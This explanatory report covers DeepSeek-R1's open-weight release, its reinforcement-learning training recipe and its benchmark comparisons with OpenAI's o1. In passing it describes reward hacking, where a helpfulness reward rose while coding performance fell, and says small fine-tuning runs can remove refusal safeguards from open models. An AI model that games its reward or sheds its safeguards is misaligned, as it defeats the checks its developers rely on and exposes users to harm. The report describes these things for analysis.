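# DeepSeek-R1 and the public capability floor: what one open release changed

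## Open models and OpenAI's o1 before January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek said that R1 performed on par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and sold access to it. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou firm that the hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds, let anyone download R1 under a licence that allows nearly any use.

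R1's release bears on an older claim in AI governance that publishing a strong model permanently raises what anyone can do without training their own. If that is right, the effects of such a release can't be reversed, and it deserves more thought beforehand than an ordinary product launch. How much R1 raised that level depends on which models people could already download just before its release.

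### What publishing the weights means

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly small amount of code that applies them. Given some text, the code computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. To set the weights, a developer first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions or reason. Training accounts for nearly all of the expense, and the resulting weights are stored as an ordinary computer file.

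Most leading developers keep their models' weights private. Users type into a website, or send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and get text back without access to the weights. A model has open weights if its developer lets others download the parameters and run them. This is narrower than open source in the full sense. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) treats openness as a matter of degree, with a model becoming more open as its developer also publishes training data, code and evaluation tools. DeepSeek keeps its training data private but publishes the weights, which is what matters for who can use a model.

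The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, described the consequences of releasing model weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital does not have to send patient records to a software company. They can also retrain it for purposes the developer never considered, such as working in a language it handles badly. The developer can neither see what they do nor stop them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or discontinue the service. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

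In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended monitoring. OpenAI announced o1 two months later.

### What o1 added

Researchers had known for some years that a language model does better on a hard problem if the prompt asks it to work step by step. The intermediate text is called a "chain of thought". Developers could also train a model on worked solutions, but DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that people have to write those solutions, which is slow, and that a model that imitates them has little chance of finding a better method.

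OpenAI took another route with o1, which it described in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It trained o1 with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers and is adjusted towards those that earn a higher reward. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this training to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when the current one was failing. The company did not publish the algorithm. A reasoning model such as o1 is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, even when the prompt does not ask for them.

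The post contained a second finding, which may have mattered more to competitors. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1's accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for RL, and it also rose as the model used more on each answer. Until then, developers had usually improved models by training bigger ones on more text, but now they could also scale RL and the computing power used for each answer.

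OpenAI compared o1 and its early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, then its main general-purpose model. The percentages below are pass@1 scores, which measure the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated samples.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
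| Codeforces (competitive programming, Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

(The body of the same post gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%.) Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts per problem, o1 scored 83% on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it outscored the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions, though OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a doctorate in all respects.

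OpenAI made these measurements itself, with o1 using its maximum computing power per answer unless otherwise stated. The gains were very large in competition mathematics and programming, where correct answers are easy to check, but slight on MMLU, where GPT-4o had little room left to improve. When OpenAI asked human raters to compare answers to open-ended prompts, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that depended on ordinary language. Calling o1 "a step beyond earlier models" is therefore fair for technical problems but rather generous for other tasks.

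On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a weaker version of o1, and a smaller model, o1-mini. The full o1 followed in December. Access was limited at first, and from 17 September OpenAI (2024) allowed customers 50 queries a week to o1-preview and 50 a day to o1-mini. The company also chose to hide the raw chain of thought from users and show them a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included the possibility of monitoring the hidden text for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. A rival that can read a model's reasoning can train its own model on that reasoning, a technique known as distillation.

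### Floor, frontier and lag

Three terms make the governance claim testable. The capability floor is the best capability that anyone can obtain from published weights without the developer's permission and without training a large model. The frontier is the best capability of any model, open or closed, available to users at a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because an open model can match a closed one in mathematics and remain well behind it in something else. NTIA had already asked the US government to track this "lag time" as an early warning, because what closed models can do today gives some idea of what will be freely available later.

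Why should the floor be permanent? Let $c(m)$ be the score of model $m$ on some measure, and let $P(t)$ be the set of all models whose weights somebody has published by date $t$. The floor is then

$$F(t)=\max_{m\in P(t)} c(m).$$

If no model ever leaves $P(t)$, then $F(t)$ cannot fall, whereas the frontier can, because companies withdraw closed models. This argument depends on whether a published model stays in the set permanently and whether people who have the file can use it.

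There is a strong case that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most open models are hosted, can delete a file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on, so one surviving copy is enough to keep a popular model available. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reaches the common conclusion that published weights remain accessible permanently, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also treat open-weight releases as irreversible.

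The second point is mostly about cost. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* notes that downloading and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The user gets the result of the training without paying for it. Adapting a model is also cheap, and NTIA expected the gap between that cost and the cost of training a model from scratch to keep widening.

Safeguards do little to change this. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning (a short round of further training on a small set of examples) can remove the refusals. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to make models resist such fine-tuning. Once one person has published an altered version, anyone can download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight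 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. It is therefore safer to define the floor by what a model can do, including what its developer trained it to refuse. The floor can also rise without a new release from a large laboratory, because users find ways to get more out of weights they already have.

"Anyone" overstates who can use the largest open models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes hardware and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) infers that, for the strongest of them, the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. NTIA made a related point about enforcement, noting that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown demand has more effect than it would against someone using a laptop. A capability floor that only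 well-equipped companies can reach still counts as a floor, but it is less public than the definition suggests.

The argument shows that a capability stays available permanently, but not that it stays important. If newer models are more capable and defences improve, a model that was alarming at its release may matter little two years later. The effect of a release also depends on what was available before it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which a release increases danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

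### Renting o1

None of this applied to o1. It belonged to the frontier because anyone who could pay for it could use it, within OpenAI's limits. It did not raise the floor, because every query went through OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could withdraw access. As NTIA observed, users can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards with a cleverly built prompt. But a company that notices such a prompt can block it for all its users at once.

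OpenAI can also retire its models. According to its *Deprecations* page, it shut down standard API access to o1-preview on 28 July 2025 and to o1-mini on 27 October 2025, and it set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o1 itself. OpenAI recommends a newer and stronger model in each case, so most customers lose little, but researchers cannot repeat an experiment on o1 once it is shut down. DeepSeek, by contrast, cannot withdraw copies of R1 that other people have already downloaded.

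### The floor on 19 January 2025

The day before R1 appeared, three open models together set the public capability floor. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion parameters and was the largest model Meta had released. It had no special training to reason at length.

DeepSeek's V3, released on 26 December 2024, was probably the strongest open model for general use. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the parameters for each token. The programmer Simon Willison found that the weights took up 687.9 gigabytes of disk, and he reported that V3 ranked second to o1 on one coding leaderboard, ahead of the listed version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So in ordinary coding, the floor was already close to the frontier before R1. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model.

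The third was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in late November 2024. It had only 32 billion parameters and Alibaba presented it as experimental, but people could download it. R1 was therefore not the first open reasoning model, and an account that assumes there were none before it will overstate its effect.

On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website and claimed that it performed at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics tests, the AIME and MATH. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item on the launch, reported that it was free for up to 50 messages a day. The model displayed its chain of thought as it went, whereas OpenAI gave only a summary. DeepSeek promised open models and an API "soon", but gave no date or licence terms. The Decoder's headline, *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1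 comes from China*, was premature because there was nothing yet to download. DeepSeek could have withdrawn public access at any time, so by the definition above R1-Lite-Preview did not move the floor. It did show that a second company had learned to build something like o1, and that the weights might later be released.

The frontier on that date was o1. OpenAI had announced results for a successor, o3, in December 2024 but had not yet released it to customers. The public lacked an open model whose developer could credibly claim that it matched the full o1 in mathematics, coding and science together.

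R1 was supposed to close that gap. How much its release changed depends on how large a step it was from V3 and QwQ-32B-Preview, how soon it came after o1, who could use it in practice given the size of its files and the machines needed to run it, and how long it mattered before newer models, open or closed, made it ordinary.

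## What DeepSeek published and how R1 was trained

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of eight models. R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek built while developing R1, have 671 billion parameters each. The other six, the distilled models, have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs. It also released code for running the models and a technical report on how it trained them.

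The report may matter almost as much as the weights. Before DeepSeek published it, developers outside OpenAI had to guess how OpenAI had trained o1. Downloading R1 gives a company one model, but learning how DeepSeek trained it lets the company try the same method on its own base model. Publishing the method does not itself raise the capability floor, because using it requires training a large model, but it helps other developers raise the floor later.

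### The licence, and what DeepSeek kept back

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 under the MIT License, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the copyright notice. V3 had come under DeepSeek's own licence, which AboutCode's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0* classes as "source-available". DeepSeek adapted that licence from OpenRAIL, a family of licences that attach conditions on responsible use, according to its licence FAQ. The FAQ already allowed any lawful use of the models, including commercial products and distillation, so the move to MIT was a smaller legal change than the announcement suggested. It mostly removed conditions and meant that developers' lawyers no longer had to review an unfamiliar licence. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, a translation of the Chinese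 press release, gives much the same reason, that non-standard licences had been a burden on developers.

The change to DeepSeek's user agreement was probably more important. The agreement now explicitly allowed website and API customers to train other models on R1's outputs. The API also returned R1's full chain of thought. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out that o1, by contrast, hid its reasoning steps. A company without the machines to run R1 could therefore buy worked solutions from DeepSeek and train a smaller model on them.

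The announcement called R1 "fully open-source", but DeepSeek did not publish V3's pre-training text, the questions and worked solutions it used to turn V3 into R1, or the full training code. In a thread titled *DeepSeek-R1* on the discussion forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, one participant asked for an account of how DeepSeek had processed and filtered its data and carried out the training. These gaps matter mostly to people who want to check or repeat the work.

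### R1-Zero

Developers normally fine-tune a base model on written-out solutions before starting RL, so that it has examples to follow. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step and applied RL directly to the base model, V3-Base. It did so because it had doubts about imitating human solutions, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in *Nature*.

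In each round of training, the model wrote several answers to a question and a program scored them. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. The prompt contained no advice about checking work or trying another approach, because DeepSeek wanted to see whether the model would develop these habits without being told to.

The score had two parts, an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. For math problems, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the reference answer and award 1 or 0. For programming problems, the code had to pass a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the markers. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning.

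DeepSeek adjusted the weights with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that it had already described in 2024. GRPO judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation.

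Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, ignoring the format reward. The mean reward is $4/16=0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. Training then makes the 4 correct answers more probable and the 12 wrong ones less probable. If only one of the 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been about $+3.87$, so training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

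The advantages enter the quantity that training tries to maximise, which for a single question is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $o_i$ to question $q$ under the updated weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The total rises when $\rho_i$ increases for a good answer or decreases for a bad one. The clip removes any gain from pushing $\rho_i$ beyond a set range in one update, which keeps a single lucky batch from distorting the model. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Because a model changes a great deal over thousands of updates, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest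 version from time to time.

The more common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically as large as the first, to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO thus seems to need less compute and tuning than PPO, but not to reach results that PPO can't.

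During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, the model mastered the easier grades early, and its accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version stops partway through an algebra derivation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for both the model and the researchers. Word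 counts are a crude measure of reasoning, because a model can write "wait" without correcting anything, but scores and answer lengths rose along with the counts. A plausible explanation is that answers containing a check were right more often, so GRPO kept making them more probable.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, its text was hard to read, and it was poor at tasks other than reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

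DeepSeek began training R1 with a few thousand worked examples, which it called cold-start data. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of many questions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples. *DeepSeek-R1* says the motive was mainly to make a better product, since users like reasoning that reads like a person's own thoughts. R1 writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

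DeepSeek then ran RL on mathematics, programming, science and logic, much as it had for R1-Zero. It added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, which reduced the language mixing but slightly lowered performance. In a separate test of the same reward on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

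For the third stage, DeepSeek used the model it had trained so far to generate training data. The model wrote several solutions to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. Where a simple rule could not check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, partly from the set it had used for V3. The combined set had 804,745 examples, averaging about 5,400 tokens, and three-quarters of them were mathematics or code. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this set instead of continuing from the earlier model, so the earlier stages influenced R1 only through these examples. DeepSeek also used the set to train the distilled models, and it was arguably the most valuable thing the company did not release.

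The last stage was a second round of RL on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary requests. DeepSeek still used rules to score the reasoning problems. Ordinary requests often have no single right answer, so for those it used reward models, which are separate models it had trained on ranked responses to predict which ones people would prefer. One scored the helpfulness of the final summary only, and another scored the harmlessness of the whole response, including the chain of thought.

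Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage on benchmarks including IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions; LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems; and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to a comparison model's.

| Version | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
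|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After cold-start examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After first RL stage | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after second RL stage) | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The cold-start examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss in mathematics to the small size of the set, and the first RL stage recovered most of it. After all four stages, R1 was only 1.9 percentage points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME, and it scored below R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%). So RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward had already produced most of the mathematical ability. The rest of the pipeline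 improved programming and, above all, made the model pleasant and practical to use. R1-Zero alone would have raised the capability floor in mathematics nearly as far, but fewer people would have wanted to run it.

### Why the answers must be checkable

If a model can raise its reward without doing the task better, RL will train it to do so, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward model, when the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is much harder to exploit, which is why DeepSeek used no neural reward model for R1-Zero.

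This requirement shaped the choice of questions. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the RL set contained 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems and some software bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check by program.

Building the checkers also took work. Programming contests do not publish their hidden tests, so when DeepSeek prepared contest problems for the cold-start data, it had an older model write candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded tests that rejected programs known to be correct, then selected those that caught programs known to be wrong. A language model can also check answers against a short reference answer, but DeepSeek found that this did not extend well to long or open-ended writing. The method therefore improves models at tasks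 with verifiable results, and its success in mathematics is only weak evidence that it would work for, say, legal advice.

DeepSeek also reported two approaches that had not worked for it. The first was rewarding each step of the reasoning separately. Defining a step is difficult, judging whether an intermediate step is right is harder, and using a model as the judge invites reward hacking. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Text offers vastly more continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. DeepSeek said others might still make these methods work, but its report could save competitors trying to reconstruct o1 some expensive experiments.

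### Why the base model must be strong

One reason to start from a capable model is that, under the GRPO formula, a model can learn only from questions it already solves some of the time. Before any RL, V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems in a single attempt, so plenty of questions drew a mix of right and wrong answers.

In DeepSeek's early attempts, RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts produced no meaningful gains on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the models started to repeat themselves. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Even after more than 10,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model scored just 47.0% on the AIME, far below R1-Zero. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's outputs worked much better.

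Size is not the only factor, though. DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version, and 18.1% against 4.6% on the 2025 exam. The base model's existing ability in the subject seems to be what counts, and using a large general model is one way to get that ability. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so the result also counters the suspicion that base models had picked up o1-style reasoning from text on the internet and RL merely brought it out.

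### Does RL add new abilities?

RL may still be bringing out abilities that the base model had acquired from ordinary text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this across several model families and RL algorithms, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The RL-trained models scored higher than their base models when $k$ was small, but lower when it was large. The paper also finds that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers, and concludes that the base model limits the RL-trained model's reasoning ability.

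An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two hard problems. It will almost certainly fail on both in a single attempt, but in 256 independent attempts it has a chance of $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99%, of solving each at least once. Suppose RL then raises the chance to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model is far better in a single attempt, but over 256 attempts it solves only the first problem, while the base model would very likely solve both. RL has made the model favor lines of reasoning that often succeed and lose some that rarely do.

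The finding fits much of what DeepSeek reported. Guo and colleagues write that pre-trained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that the key to unlocking it is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. But they also claim that unrestricted RL can lead to new reasoning abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is evidence against that stronger claim, at least for the training methods it covers.

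The dispute continues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which usually means ordering the questions from easier to harder. The arithmetic of GRPO offers a reason this could help. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but after practice on easier problems it may solve that problem once in 16 attempts and can then start learning from it.

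For most users, the dispute matters less than it seems to. Someone who asks a question once needs the first answer to be right, and 256 candidate answers are useless to a person who can't tell which is correct. The dispute matters more for work that can be checked automatically, such as code with good tests, where one can generate many attempts and keep the one that passes. If RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, then part of what R1 offered was already latent in V3-Base, whose weights DeepSeek had published in December 2024. R1 let people use those abilities without having to generate a great many attempts and check them, or run RL on a 671-billion-parameter model.

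*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can give a smaller model reasoning patterns it did not have. If so, permission to distil R1 was more useful than the RL recipe to developers with weak base models, while companies with strong base models stood to gain from the recipe as well.

### How much of the method DeepSeek disclosed

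The January 2025 report was enough to show a competent laboratory what to try. It gave the GRPO formula, the reward rules, R1-Zero's prompt, the order of the four training stages and the two failed approaches. It omitted the learning rates, the batch sizes, the number of RL questions and the model's performance after each stage.

DeepSeek filled in many of these gaps later. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, added the scores for each stage and a safety evaluation. The long version of *DeepSeek-R1* from January 2026 includes the make-up of the training sets, the comparison with PPO, the prompts used to generate data, an estimate of the training cost and settings for some of the runs. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, for example, each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and DeepSeek updated the reference copy every 400 steps. Details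 like these let another team start from settings that worked instead of searching for them.

The first version of the report gives R1-Zero's final AIME score as 71.0%, while both later versions give 77.9%. Its GPQA Diamond score also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%, but its scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces stayed the same. The main result holds with either AIME figure, since both are very large gains on the 15.6% at the start of training, but comparisons that quote R1-Zero's score should include the version used.

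The data remain the largest gap. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek released "data samples". The January 2026 version states that DeepSeek has released both its supervised and its RL data, but the text has only "xxx" where the web address should be. Anyone who wants to repeat the work has to collect the questions and build the checkers themselves. Worked solutions are easier to get, because R1 can write them and its licence allows training on its output.

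## R1 compared with o1 and with earlier open models

DeepSeek based its claim that R1 performed on par with o1 on a table of benchmark scores. In that table, the gap between R1 and o1 shows how much of the frontier stayed closed, and the gap between the best earlier open models and R1 shows how far the capability floor moved. R1 could match o1 on a test without moving the floor much if o1 had barely been ahead of V3 on that test.

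### DeepSeek's scores

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with V3, o1-mini and "o1-1217", the version of the full o1 dated 17 December 2024. The QwQ-32B-Preview column below has Alibaba's own figures, as given in BestHub's *Exploring the Limits and Benchmarks of Qwen’s QwQ‑32B‑Preview AI Model*. DeepSeek's score for that model follows in brackets where it differs.

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | V3 | o1-mini | o1-1217 | R1 |
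|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 39.2% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.2% (54.5%) | 59.1% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (rating) | – | 1,134 | 1,820 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% (41.9%) | 36.2% | 53.8% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 42.0% | 41.6% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | – | 88.5% | 85.2% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

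AIME problems have whole-number answers, which the model must work out without options to choose from. The two 2024 exams have 30 problems in total. MATH-500 has 500 problems, many of them much easier than the AIME's. GPQA Diamond, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, is multiple-choice, as is MMLU.

The other three tests involve programming. For Codeforces, DeepSeek gave the models problems from ten contests in the site's second division and calculated the rating that a human competitor with the same results would have. The LiveCodeBench problems it used date from August 2024 to January 2025. SWE-bench Verified is the closest to a programmer's job, because the model gets a report of a real bug in a software project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

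OpenAI's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so DeepSeek copied o1-1217's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself. Two laboratories can use different prompts, limits and sampling settings, which can change scores considerably. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks on many developers' models, measured 61% for o1-mini and 49% for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, within about a point of DeepSeek's figures. But it measured 58% for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while DeepSeek reported 65.0%. Their scores for QwQ-32B-Preview differ by 8 to 11 points. A lead of two or three points between R1 and o1 is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

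### From R1 up to o1

R1 and o1 are practically level on five of the seven tests. R1 leads by 0.6 points on AIME 2024, which is less than a fifth of one problem, by four or five problems out of 500 on MATH-500, and by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. It leads by 2.5 points on LiveCodeBench.

Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. Under the usual Elo formula, a competitor rated $d$ points above another should finish ahead with probability

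$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

OpenAI's model is 32 points ahead, so $P\approx0.55$, which is close to a coin toss.

On GPQA Diamond, o1 leads by 4.2 points. R1 got 28.5% of the questions wrong and o1 24.3%, so R1 made about 17% more errors, though The Decoder described the gap at the time as a slight edge. DeepSeek marks the difference as statistically significant, but its test accounts only for chance, not for differences in how the two companies ran the questions. In early 2025, Epoch AI also ranked o1 first on GPQA Diamond and found that the best American models were consistently ahead of the best models from elsewhere. On MMLU, o1 leads by one point.

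R1 trailed o1 by wider margins on two tests in DeepSeek's full comparison. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, R1 answered 30.1% correctly, against 47.0% for o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. This gap is unsurprising, because RL on mathematics and code does little to teach a model such facts. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, R1 scored 53.3% and o1 61.7%. The description "on par with o1" therefore does not fit all the results DeepSeek published.

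On Chatbot Arena, a website run by researchers, ordinary users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. This is some evidence that R1 matched o1 on everyday questions, though four days is a short time to collect votes and people can prefer a wrong answer.

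### From the earlier open models up to R1

The strongest earlier open model differs from test to test. Let its score, the baseline, be $B$. The share of the distance to o1 that R1 covered is then

$$s=\frac{c(\text{R1})-B}{c(\text{o1})-B}.$$

On AIME 2024, the baseline is QwQ-32B-Preview's 50.0%. R1 raised the floor by 29.8 points, so $s=29.8/29.2$, or 102%. On Codeforces, R1 gained 895 points over the V3 baseline, so $s$ is 97%. Under the Elo formula, R1 has a better than 99% chance of finishing ahead of V3. On LiveCodeBench, R1 scored 24 points above DeepSeek's figure for QwQ-32B-Preview and 16 points above Alibaba's. R1 solved every easy problem, 83% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones.

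On GPQA Diamond, R1 closed 75% of the gap between V3 and o1, or 60% of the gap between QwQ-32B-Preview and o1 if we accept Alibaba's score for QwQ. With V3 as the baseline, R1 closed 31% of the gap on Aider-Polyglot and 24% on SimpleQA.

SWE-bench Verified shows why both distances matter. R1 covered the whole distance to o1, so $s$ is 104%, but that distance was only 6.9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not use long chains of thought, scored 50.8%, above both o1 and R1. Matching o1 at repairing software was a modest achievement because o1 had not moved the frontier there. DeepSeek concedes that R1 was not hugely better than V3 on software engineering, and explains that it had done little RL on such tasks because testing a proposed repair takes a long time, which slows down RL.

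R1 was worse than V3 in a few respects. It scored 83.3% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, compared with V3's 86.1%. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, it scored 63.7% compared with V3's 68.0%. Someone who mainly needed output in an exact format had no strong reason to switch from V3.

Part of R1's advantage over QwQ-32B-Preview was reliability. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built QwQ-32B-Preview, warned that the model could switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer. Even so, according to BestHub, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that QwQ-32B-Preview had overtaken Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024 on an index that combines seven tests.

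Four of those seven are AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which also make up more than half of the table above. Any model with R1's strengths will score highly on an index built this way. A high score on it therefore adds less evidence that R1 matches o1 than a high score on an independent test of different skills would.

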